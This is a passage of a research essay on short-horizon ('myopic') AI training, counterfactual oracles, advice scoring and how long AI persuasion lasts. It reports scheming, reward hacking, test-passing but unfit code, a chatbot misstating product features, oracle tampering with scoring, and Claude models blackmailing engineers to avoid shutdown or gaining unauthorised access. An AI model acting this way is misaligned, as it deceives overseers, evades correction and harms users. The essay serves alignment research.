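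Even between steps, MONA removes the incentive to plan a hack but doesn't guarantee that none will occur. A short-sighted system may set up a long hack by accident because the first move brings a high immediate reward. A longer horizon also doesn't always mean more reward. The MONA paper gives a small decision problem in which a system with a one-step horizon gains 91 points in total and one with a two-step horizon loses 91. The paper considers an accidental hack far less dangerous than a planned one, which seems right. Written in January 2025, it recommended better monitoring over MONA for the systems of the time and presented MONA as preparation for much stronger ones.

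### Where an episode really ends

Both proposals assume that developers know where an episode ends. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the natural unit the developers have chosen, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training puts direct pressure on a system to care about the consequences of its actions. This period can't last longer than training. If training runs from January to July, no adjustment to the system can depend on what an action caused a year later. But the incentivized episode can be much longer than the unit the developers had in mind.

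Carlsmith gives an example in which each day is an intuitive episode, and an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the day is also the incentivized episode, training should teach the agent to take the point. If the agent learns to give instead, training is pressuring it to care about the next day, even if the developers call each day a separate episode.

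Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran a test of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though it weren't there, and a change to the training method may reveal it. They set the discount factor γ to 0 and had simple agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Plain learning methods usually left the incentive to cooperate hidden, as intended. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This often produced agents that cooperated with their future selves. The outer loop compares agents after many steps, so it favours those whose earlier choices led to higher rewards later, even though the learning inside each agent ignores the future.

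More surprisingly, a method called Q-learning sometimes did the same without any outer loop. Of five agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, three learned to defect and two learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time. A likely explanation is that Q-learning estimates the reward that accompanies each action, whether or not the action caused it. In the 10-point example, an agent that happens to give several days in a row keeps receiving 10 points for having given the day before. Its estimate for giving therefore rises, even though giving earns nothing that day.

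Krueger and colleagues proposed moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent stays to benefit from its earlier investment. This worked in their simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had produced recommenders that changed users' interests faster and further.

Developers can make the reward depend only on the episode, but they have to check the whole training process. Carlsmith believes some common methods keep the incentivized episode short by default, and he notes that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than the learning inside them. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a survey of ways systems might come to care about later outcomes, adds that engineers create an informal outer loop when they tune a training process and keep what works. It leaves open whether this selection is strong enough to matter.

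For the coding service, such a loop could easily span years. Suppose the developer releases eight versions and builds the next generation from the one that has kept the most clients after a year. No training run scores what happens after delivery, but the developer's choice depends on it and so favours programs that keep hospitals satisfied, or perhaps dependent. Choosing one version out of eight provides only three bits of selection, which is far too little to build an elaborate plan, though repeated choices would add up.

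### Other goals that earn the same reward

Even if the developers get the episode right, training may still produce a system with a goal other than its reward. Carlsmith imagines training a system to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. A system whose goal is to collect gold coins for all time might do equally well in every ten-minute trial, so the rewards wouldn't distinguish it from one whose goal ends with the trial. He compares this with evolution, which has never selected anyone for their effects a trillion years ahead, though some people care about what happens then.

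Training can correct a system that gives up coins now for coins later, but not if the system never faces that choice in training, or recognises that it is in training and takes the coins now to avoid correction. Longer episodes probably increase the risk. Carlsmith suspects that a system trained on month-long tasks would be more used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so a goal without a time limit could develop more easily. If so, a four-hour episode helps somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee that the system won't develop such a goal.

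*Non-myopia stories* suggests that a goal without a deadline may also be simpler, and that training may favour simple goals. "Collect stamps" is shorter than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight". A language model might instead pick up long-term goals from a character it is imitating, such as an ambitious executive. A system might also want only blue stamps while the reward counts every colour. If it cares only about today, it passes up other stamps and training corrects it. But a system that cares about the future may collect every colour to keep training from changing its preference for blue. This earns more reward, so training might make the system care about the future before making it want every colour. Training could instead correct the goal, and nobody knows which change would be easier.

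*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes how a system might act to benefit future episodes without caring about them. In its example, pressing a button adds 1 point in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that values only the current episode should press. But it may reason that the agent in the previous episode was almost identical and must have made the same choice. If both press, it ends up with −9 points, and if both refrain, it ends up with 0, so refraining looks better. This reasoning is valid under some decision theories. Ordinary training would tend to remove it, because agents that press still score higher within each episode, but training can't correct a system once the training has ended.

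None of these routes is inevitable, and most remain speculative. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive that reinforcement learning creates but can't rule out goals that a model acquires in other ways. Such goals are also hard to test for. To find out whether a model pursues reward, researchers need to see what it does when it believes that nobody is monitoring it or that the graders want something different. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) explains that such tests depend on first giving the model a false belief, and that the best current method is to train it further on invented documents. The test reveals little if the model doesn't adopt the belief.

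### Looking ahead on the judge's behalf

Richard Ngo, who doubted that the limits on Drexler's services would survive competition, also published a set of arguments against myopic training in 2020. In one of them, he challenges the third premise. A reward that depends only on events within the episode can still reflect expected future effects, because the person giving it may be estimating them.

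*Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a system that adds features to a company's software. A programmer scores each feature by guessing how many new users it will bring. The system learns to predict user numbers itself and chooses the features with the best forecasts. The reward depends only on what happens before the episode ends, yet the system now chooses features for their effects over the following months.

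The hospital would probably want this, since a judge who asked how each program would serve patients over ten years might have given the shortest-first rule a lower score. MONA's approval reward has the same purpose, and without it the method would be of little use for work that needs preparation. The third premise therefore tends to fail when developers have made a short-sighted system useful for long-term work.

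The reply is that the system looks ahead only in ways its judge would endorse. A plan that works only if the judge doesn't understand it earns no extra approval, so training doesn't favor it. This is a substantial protection if the system wants the judge's approval. But a system that wants user growth for its own sake would earn the same scores as long as the judge guessed well, and it might behave very differently later. Carlsmith adds that guessing about the future is less precise than observing what happens. A judge may see that a product will probably make the company successful in three years without being able to tell whether it will also harm other people along the way.

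Ngo also argued that myopic training demands too much of the supervisor, who has to work out in advance whether an unusual move is a good one. Under ordinary training, the result will show this. Farquhar and colleagues concede part of the objection. They doubt that MONA could have found a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. They also prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting position, a system that fully maximises the MONA objective does at least as well as the expert. Developers could raise that standard by giving the overseer more time, a research team or the help of other AI systems.

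Ngo also objects that if a supervisor watches a whole sequence of actions before rating each one, a sequence that ends by deceiving the supervisor will earn high ratings throughout. MONA addresses this by having the supervisor rate each action before seeing its consequences. This removes the reward for a deception that needs several steps, but a single misleading report can still deceive the supervisor.

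Defenders of myopic training also make the general argument that errors in approval should do less damage than errors in an ordinary reward. A reward that slightly mismeasures success can make an extreme plan score highest, and nobody has to agree to the plan as it unfolds. With approval, the overseer would have to approve each step, and would presumably object when a berry-picking robot began taking over the neighbouring farms. Ngo answered that the approvals aren't independent, since they all come from the same person's idea of what leads to good results. An overseer who judged schedules by the number of operations per day would approve the shortest-first rule every time.

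## What short-horizon training fails to improve

Even if myopic training works exactly as its designers hope, and the coding service aims at nothing beyond its four hours, the last premise still has to hold. The effects that the service doesn't aim at must be acceptable. Myopic training can remove a system's reasons to cause harm after the episode, but it doesn't give the system a reason to prevent such harm. Similarly, an electrician with nothing against a house's future owners may still leave a loose wire behind the plaster.

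### Two programs with the same score

Suppose the service could write either of two scheduling programs. Program A identifies each operation with a five-digit number, and program B uses ten digits. The hospital performs 33,000 operations a year, so program A runs out of numbers just after its third year and stops working.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed on the day of delivery | all | all |
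| Reward under a myopic objective | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reward if the objective counted the share of ten years in working order | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Training changes a system in response to differences in reward, and the myopic objective gives both programs the same maximum reward. More training or a more capable system therefore wouldn't help. Which program the service writes depends on habits it learned elsewhere, perhaps from the code it was first trained on.

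Even this neutrality is easily lost. Suppose the objective subtracts 0.01 for each minute of computing, and program B takes an extra minute to work out how many numbers the hospital will need. Program B then scores 0.01 less than program A, so training favours program A, even though it will fail. Precautions usually take extra work up front, so an objective that rewards speed or brevity tends to discourage them.

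Human programmers make this sort of mistake too, and hospitals accept some faults in everything they buy, which is reasonable when the faults are rare, cheap and easy to fix. But a programmer who expects a phone call when the numbers run out has some reason to check that there are enough digits, whereas nobody can phone the service.

### Fixes that pass the tests

Objectives for code often count little besides whether it passes tests, so it matters what tests leave out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured part of this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems in open-source software that uses automated tests to check proposed fixes. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 fixes by five AI models. Most of the fixes had passed the tests.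 The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

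Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The acceptance rate barely rose between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, although many fixes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. The next model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly on quality, so models can get better at it.

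METR gave each model one attempt and no feedback, and thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. The study doesn't show that test-based training caused these faults, and its newest model is from 2025. Still, it's good evidence that work can pass tests without being fit to keep.

Untidy code causes the most trouble when somebody has to extend it. Suppose the scheduling program passes its tests but states the number of operating rooms in forty places instead of one. When the hospital opens another room, a new run of the service has four hours to update the program and no memory of the first run. Adding a special case for the new room may be quicker than finding and changing all forty places. The following year's run then has to work around that special case as well. Every run can earn full marks while leaving the program harder to change, because the reward for each change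 doesn't account for the work it adds to later ones.

METR judged each fix once, in isolation, so its figures don't measure this kind of decay. Developers could reward a run for how easily later runs extend its code. But that reward would depend on what happens after the run, which would again encourage multi-step reward hacking.

### Ratings before and after the purchase

A short-sighted objective can make later outcomes worse if what pleases the judge now also causes harm later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the prices and features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.

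A larger language model played the customers and picked the better of two conversations, and the chatbot learned from these choices. In one version, the larger model chose as soon as the conversations ended. In the other, called hindsight simulation, it first received a simulation of what the customer bought and whether the product met the customer's need.

The researchers also calculated how well each customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

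With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while this true utility fell below zero, so customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose.

Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and the researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return it.

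| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ordinary feedback would have recorded only the first row, where the worse chatbot is slightly ahead.

The harm in this experiment was easy to simulate because it depended on one feature of one product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer-term and more complex consequences would need a more elaborate simulation. In the hospital example, the simulation would have to include a doubled waiting list.

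Training could also favour scheduling programs that do well in the simulator for reasons that don't hold in the hospital, because simulating a program means running it. The paper argues that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the simulated outcome, since the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's attempts to persuade, but the program itself can still affect the result. Reward hacking returned in a similar way in the MONA experiments when a frozen copy of the model finished the task.

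### Teaching a system to care

Another remedy is to give the service some concern for what its program will do. AI companies already try something like this when they train models to be harmless. Carlsmith points out that the training may use only short conversations, but developers also want models to avoid causing harm much later. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the model should refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. It also shouldn't complete a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later.

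A model that refuses a task because of an explosion ten years away seems to care about something beyond its episode, which is what developers use myopia to prevent. Carlsmith worries that such concerns could motivate scheming, in which a system behaves well during training to gain power later. Developers therefore seem to have to choose between a service that doesn't care whether its program fails in year three and one that does care and might act on that in ways nobody requested.

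An AI service may be able to consider effects years ahead without having much reason to seek power. For example, it can obey the rule "don't deliver a program that you expect to harm patients" by delivering nothing, even if the harm would come years later. Power would be much more useful for a long-term goal such as "make sure that no patient in the region waits too long", which would give the service reasons to keep running, watch the hospitals and acquire influence over them. However, a model with either the rule or the goal would refuse the same requests in a short conversation, so the training might not distinguish them.

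Carlsmith also describes a setup in which a person, rather than the AI system, holds the long-term goal. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and pursues only the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the system's best strategy is to suggest steps that really lead to the billion.

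MONA's approval reward follows the same idea. It gives the system what Farquhar and colleagues call "foresight that makes sense to the overseer". An overseer who asked how long the operation numbers would last would give program B more approval than program A.

If this supervision fails because the system can persuade people to reward plans that won't work, Carlsmith expects the system to produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for seizing power. That is reassuring about the risk of a takeover, but it doesn't address the hospital's problem, because its existing program also looked good and didn't work in year six.

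Relying on the overseer's foresight also wastes whatever the system notices and the overseer doesn't. If an indifferent service realises that five digits won't be enough, it has no reason to say so unless somebody rewards warnings, and the overseer would then have to tell useful warnings from padding. A service that cared about the patients would report the problem without a reward. This difference matters more the further a system's knowledge exceeds its overseer's.

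Developers could try to combine MONA with training in good character, but the character would then be a source of goals that MONA can't rule out.

### How far the concern carries over

No training set can include every fault that might appear in year six, so a concern learned in some situations has to carry over to others. Recent evidence on this comes from tests of a different kind of harm, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of the harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools, and what the model learned there didn't fully carry over to the scenarios, where it acted through tools.

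The researchers first trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and showed an assistant behaving well. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

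A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, produced the same improvement. This took 3 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, instead of 85 million. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on close imitations of the tests had improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on such audits, so the higher scores hid a remaining problem.

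In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI characters. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the researchers say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged that. A service trained for good character and then rewarded only for passing tests would be at risk of learning to do so.

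The effects of training the shopping chatbots also carried over to other tasks, though to a smaller degree. On a general benchmark, training with hindsight raised a model's average score for avoiding false statements from 0.44 to 0.50, while training with immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

Other results suggest the carry-over is hard to predict. Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026) rewarded an open model for traits such as truthfulness and saw improvements in areas that the training hadn't covered, which reproduced a result from OpenAI. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for newer models,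 which also had less room to improve.

Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Earlier that year, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

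In all these tests of blackmail and sabotage, the harm is obvious when the AI makes its choice, but nothing about the scheduling program would have looked like a temptation. A service could care a great deal about patients and still write the shortest-first rule if it never considered what would happen when the waiting list doubled.

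## Advice, predictions and persuasive text

The scheduling program runs every night whether or not anyone agrees with it, but advice takes effect only if someone acts on it. Suppose the hospital had instead asked an AI service for advice, and the service had spent an hour writing a six-page report that recommended keeping one operating room free for long operations, and then stopped. If a manager reads the report, believes it and gives the order, the room may stay reserved for ten years.

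An advice service can improve results by giving better advice or by making the reader more likely to follow whatever advice it gives. Training that rewards results reinforces both, and the second may be much easier. Drexler discusses this problem in his report.

### Advice scored as if the client had taken it

Drexler's solution is to score advice by the result it would have if the hospital followed it. Let p be the probability that the hospital follows the advice, and V the value of following it, with a refusal worth zero. An objective that rewards actual results gives the advice a score of p × V, while Drexler's gives it a score of V.

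Suppose reserving the room is worth 10. A plain report, which includes the fact that many surgeons will dislike the change, has a 0.2 chance of acceptance. Slanting the report by omitting this fact and exaggerating the danger of doing nothing raises the chance to 0.9.

| | Plain report | Slanted report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the hospital follows the advice | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Value if the hospital follows it | 10 | 10 |
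| Score for the result | 2 | 9 |
| Score for the result if accepted | 10 | 10 |

Under the first objective, slanting the report more than quadruples the score without improving the advice. Drexler expects an adviser with this objective to at least distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks. An adviser with the second objective gains nothing by distorting them.

The system also gains nothing by writing a plain report. Both reports score 10, just as the scheduling programs with five-digit and ten-digit numbers tied under a myopic objective, so the training would not remove a habit of slanted writing that the system picked up elsewhere. Developers who want plain reports have to reward plainness separately.

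The second objective can also reward a plan that helps nobody. A plan worth 1,000 scores 1,000 and beats the reserved room even if no hospital would ever adopt it. Drexler suggests asking for a set of options with different costs, benefits and risks, and letting the client choose. An option belongs in the set if no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The hospital might choose between the reserved room and evening operating sessions, which cost more but don't annoy the surgeons. Drexler adds that the options still have to be good. An adviser with no reason to manipulate anyone can still propose a plan that meets the request literally but does damage.

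### When wording changes who accepts

The argument depends on Drexler's premise that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, is independent of how probable the action is. This is true for a single hospital whose circumstances the adviser knows. It can fail if the adviser writes for many clients, or for one it knows little about, because the wording may affect some kinds of client more than others.

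Suppose 200 hospitals receive the report. Half have spare recovery beds and would each gain 18 from reserving a room. The other half have no spare beds and would each gain 2. If a fifth of each group follows a plain report, 40 hospitals accept, and their average gain is 10. Suppose the adviser then adds an alarming paragraph about what can go wrong without spare beds. Acceptance in the second group falls from 20 hospitals to 5, while the first group ignores the paragraph. The average gain among the 25 hospitals that accept is (20 × 18 + 5 × 2) / 25 = 14.8.

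The score has risen by almost half, although the recommendation is the same and the total benefit has fallen from 400 to 370. An adviser trained on this score learns to drive away clients who would gain only a little. Sometimes people want this. If the second group would lose by following the advice, an honest warning would also raise the score, so the score can't be used to distinguish honest warnings from scares.

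The effect is worse if developers measure how well clients do afterwards rather than how much they gain from the advice. The adviser then scores best by appealing to hospitals that would have done well anyway, just as a surgeon can raise their success rate by declining difficult patients.

One fix is to average over all 200 hospitals as if every one had followed the advice, which gives 10 for either wording. But the developers would need to know what would have happened if the hospitals that refused had followed it. Finding that out might require a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to make the change, or a good simulation.

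Even the repaired score can reward exaggeration, because wording can affect how thoroughly people carry out advice. For example, an exaggerated report would score higher if it made the staff more enthusiastic and raised the gain from 10 to 12. Drexler's distinction is still useful because it removes the large, direct reward for getting people to say yes. The remaining incentive to exaggerate is probably smaller and harder to exploit.

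Drexler warns of a different weakness, outside the training objective. If developers compete and success is measured by demand for their systems' answers, the market favours appealing advice even if no training run does. He expects such advice to be harmful often, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. The same kind of outer loop arises when a developer builds each generation from the version that kept the most clients. Drexler thinks the leading concern will probably be people who use AI to deceive for profit and power, and that effective countermeasures will also need AI-written communication that reaches large audiences.

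### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts as well as advice, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts even though it recommends nothing. If a hospital publishes a forecast of eighteen-week waits, some patients will go elsewhere and the wait may turn out to be twelve weeks. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. The usual example is a bank that fails because depositors hear it will and withdraw their money.

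Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose a service must publish the probability that a bank will survive the year, and it loses points equal to the square of its error. If it publishes 95%, depositors stay calm and the bank survives with probability 95%. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0475. If it publishes 0%, depositors panic, the bank is certain to fail, and the loss is zero. Each forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it, but the service scores better with the one that ruins the bank, because a certain failure is easier to predict than a likely survival.

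Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this danger in their low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of approved answers that people then read. The worst questions for it are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely. Better questions are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. Suppose a company's shares were going to rise the most anyway, and naming it makes them rise further. The forecast affects the market, but the oracle had no real choice about which company to name.

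### An answer for a world where nobody reads it

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with the problem by rewarding only answers that nobody sees. It works in four steps:

1. People ask about a quantity F that they will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle writes down an answer, o.
3. With some small probability, an erasure event occurs. The answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits for F, compares it with o and gives the reward.
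4. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². Suppose F is a profit that will be 4 or 8 with equal probability. The answer 6 is always wrong by 2 and scores −4. The answer 8 is right half the time and wrong by 4 the other half, so it averages −8. In general, the average score is minus the variance of F, minus the squared difference between o and the expected value of F. The oracle can't change the variance, so it does best by answering with the expected value of F.

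Because I is 0 whenever people read the answer o, only the erased cases affect the expected score. In those cases nobody has seen o, so it can't influence F. The best answer is therefore E(F | erasure), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. If one answer in a hundred is erased, every expected score shrinks to a hundredth, but the best answer stays the same.

The oracle gets no reward for persuading a reader to release it, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the message. (BoMAI's locked door has a similar purpose.) The answers can be long for the same reason. People can also ask many questions at once and add up the scores, which they couldn't safely do with the low-bandwidth oracle.

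### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted, and a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company due to earn 6, with a public forecast of 6, therefore earned

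0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, as intended, but its error on public forecasts did not. Under the rule, a perfect counterfactual forecast is too low by 30% of the hidden profit, so the average squared error across the 26 companies settles at about 19.

Someone might try to correct the forecast by announcing 7.8 instead. The company would then earn 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and the new forecast would be too low as well. The corrections stop at the number x that remains true after its own announcement:

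x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so 0.4x = 4.2 and x = 10.5.

An oracle rewarded for its public forecasts would learn to predict 10.5, which would be correct, but 4.5 of that exists only because of the announcement. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 correctly estimates what the company would have earned without the announcement, although it is lower than what the company will report. An investor who wants to know whether the business is sound should prefer the forecast of 6.

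The oracle's answer of 6 still raised the company's profit by 1.8. The design removes the oracle's reason to choose an answer for its influence, but its answers can still affect what people do. A manager who misunderstands an honest forecast can do as much damage as one misled by the oracle.

### What the counterfactual oracle can't answer

The automatic system must be able to score the answer without human help, which limits the questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment in the erased cases, when nobody knows what the oracle said. The hospital would have the same problem if it asked how a new scheduling program would perform, because it would sometimes have to install the program without seeing the forecast.

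Training an oracle on long-range questions is slow as well as expensive. The oracle learns only from answers its operators don't read, so to train it on what happens in year six, they would have to hide some answers for six years.

The method also depends on people not asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle can foresee that they will, its best answer describes a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast, and the forecasts can influence events again. This rule might be hard to keep, because the people who most need an answer will be the most tempted to ask again. Finally, the scoring system has to be secure against tampering, because an oracle that could alter the record of F during an erasure would have a reason to do so.

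Within these limits, the design suits warnings well. The hospital can ask, "How many patients will wait more than eighteen weeks, if nobody reads this forecast?", which is close to what it needs to know. If the number is high and the hospital acts on it, the forecast will turn out to be false, but this won't lower the oracle's score. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) later constructed a counterfactual oracle as one case of a broader method, in which a system works out the best action in a model that deliberately differs from the real world, then takes that action in the real one.

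### How long AI persuasion lasts

Researchers have also begun to measure how much a short exchange with an AI system changes people's minds. These experiments are well suited to studying bounded tasks because each conversation ends after a few minutes and the researchers question the same people again weeks later.

The best-known early result is from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to their reasons. A control group talked with it about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and belief had not recovered two months later.

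In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a programming error had added extra rows to the public data. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The summary of the corrected data still gives a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. Only the first study included follow-ups, after ten days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from the smaller group.

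Political opinions seem to return further toward where they started. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the first experiment, talking with GPT-4o moved opinions by roughly nine points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, about three to four points.

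Hackenburg and colleagues also compared a fixed 200-word message with conversations. With the larger model GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them by about 10.5. A fixed text therefore persuades each reader less, but new people can keep reading it after the system has stopped. The follow-up figures are for conversations, so they don't show how long the effect of a written report lasts.

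The other large study of 2025, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, concerned elections. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes in late summer 2024 with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, puts the resulting shift in opinion at around 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than an average political advertisement achieves. About a third of the shift, less than one point, remained a month later. An effect of that size would matter mainly in a close election, and only if very many voters had such conversations.

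### Selecting for agreement

The British experiments also tested something close to Drexler's first objective. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion the most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With two open-source models, this raised the average shift in opinion from 7.3 points to about 9.6. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although replies were not selected for being false.

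Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised persuasion by 2.3 points more than simply asking them to be persuasive, but it made some models much less accurate. Under this instruction, a newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to explain the gain in persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. The models probably persuaded people by making many claims, and the more claims they made, the less accurate those claims were.

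This makes review harder because there are more claims to check. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is about four times the average of 5.6 claims per conversation in the experiments.

Later work suggests that developers can limit how well AI models promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after talking with a model that promoted the theory. But telling the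 model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs.

Those corrections support Drexler's expectation that AI-written communication would be part of the defence. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes newer research that also supports it, in which chatbots countered conspiracy theories that were still emerging. However, a correction has to reach the people who believed the original, which is easier in an experiment because the researchers already know who those people are.

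### What fading does and doesn't limit

A single follow-up can't show whether persuasion eventually wears off, which would limit how long a bad report affects its readers. If a third of the effect remains after one month, the same rate of loss might continue, leaving less than 1% after five months. Or the people who were going to change back may already have done so, and the remaining third may last for years. In the conspiracy study, the effect persisted across two follow-ups, which fits the second pattern better, but a belief about one disputed event may behave differently from a political preference that people see challenged in the news every day. None of these follow-ups went beyond about two months.

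Even if a belief fades completely, the effects of acting on it can last. A voter whom a chatbot persuades in the last week of October may return to their old opinion by December, but the winner of the election serves a full term. Similarly, the hospital's manager could read a slanted report on Monday and sign a ten-year contract on Friday. By the time the manager has doubts, leaving the contract may cost more than staying in it.

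## Software and engineered designs

Software can become as hard to leave as a ten-year contract, though nobody has to sign anything.

In the scheduling program's first week, the hospital could drop it and return to its old method the next morning. Suppose in the second year the payroll department starts using the program's schedules to calculate overtime, and in the third year two other hospitals copy the program and adapt it. Removing the original program would now mean changing the payroll system too. A correction at the first hospital wouldn't reach the other two unless somebody there heard about it. These decisions were all sensible, and people made them long after the AI service had stopped.

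Most software depends on a great deal of other code, because programmers build on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code they download from public repositories. A package's author usually doesn't know who has installed it.

Old code also survives because deleting it is riskier for the programmer than leaving it in place. Removing a line that something else needs will cause a failure that day, while a faulty line that stays may cause no trouble for years.

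### How long flaws stay in code

Nobody keeps a register of faults like the shortest-first rule, but there is a public one for security vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) used it to study 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* For each vulnerability, they took the change that fixed it and traced the surrounding lines back through the project's history to estimate when the flaw had entered. A single estimate could easily be wrong by two or three years, but the errors largely cancelled out. For 1,171 vulnerabilities whose starting dates were known, the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too long.

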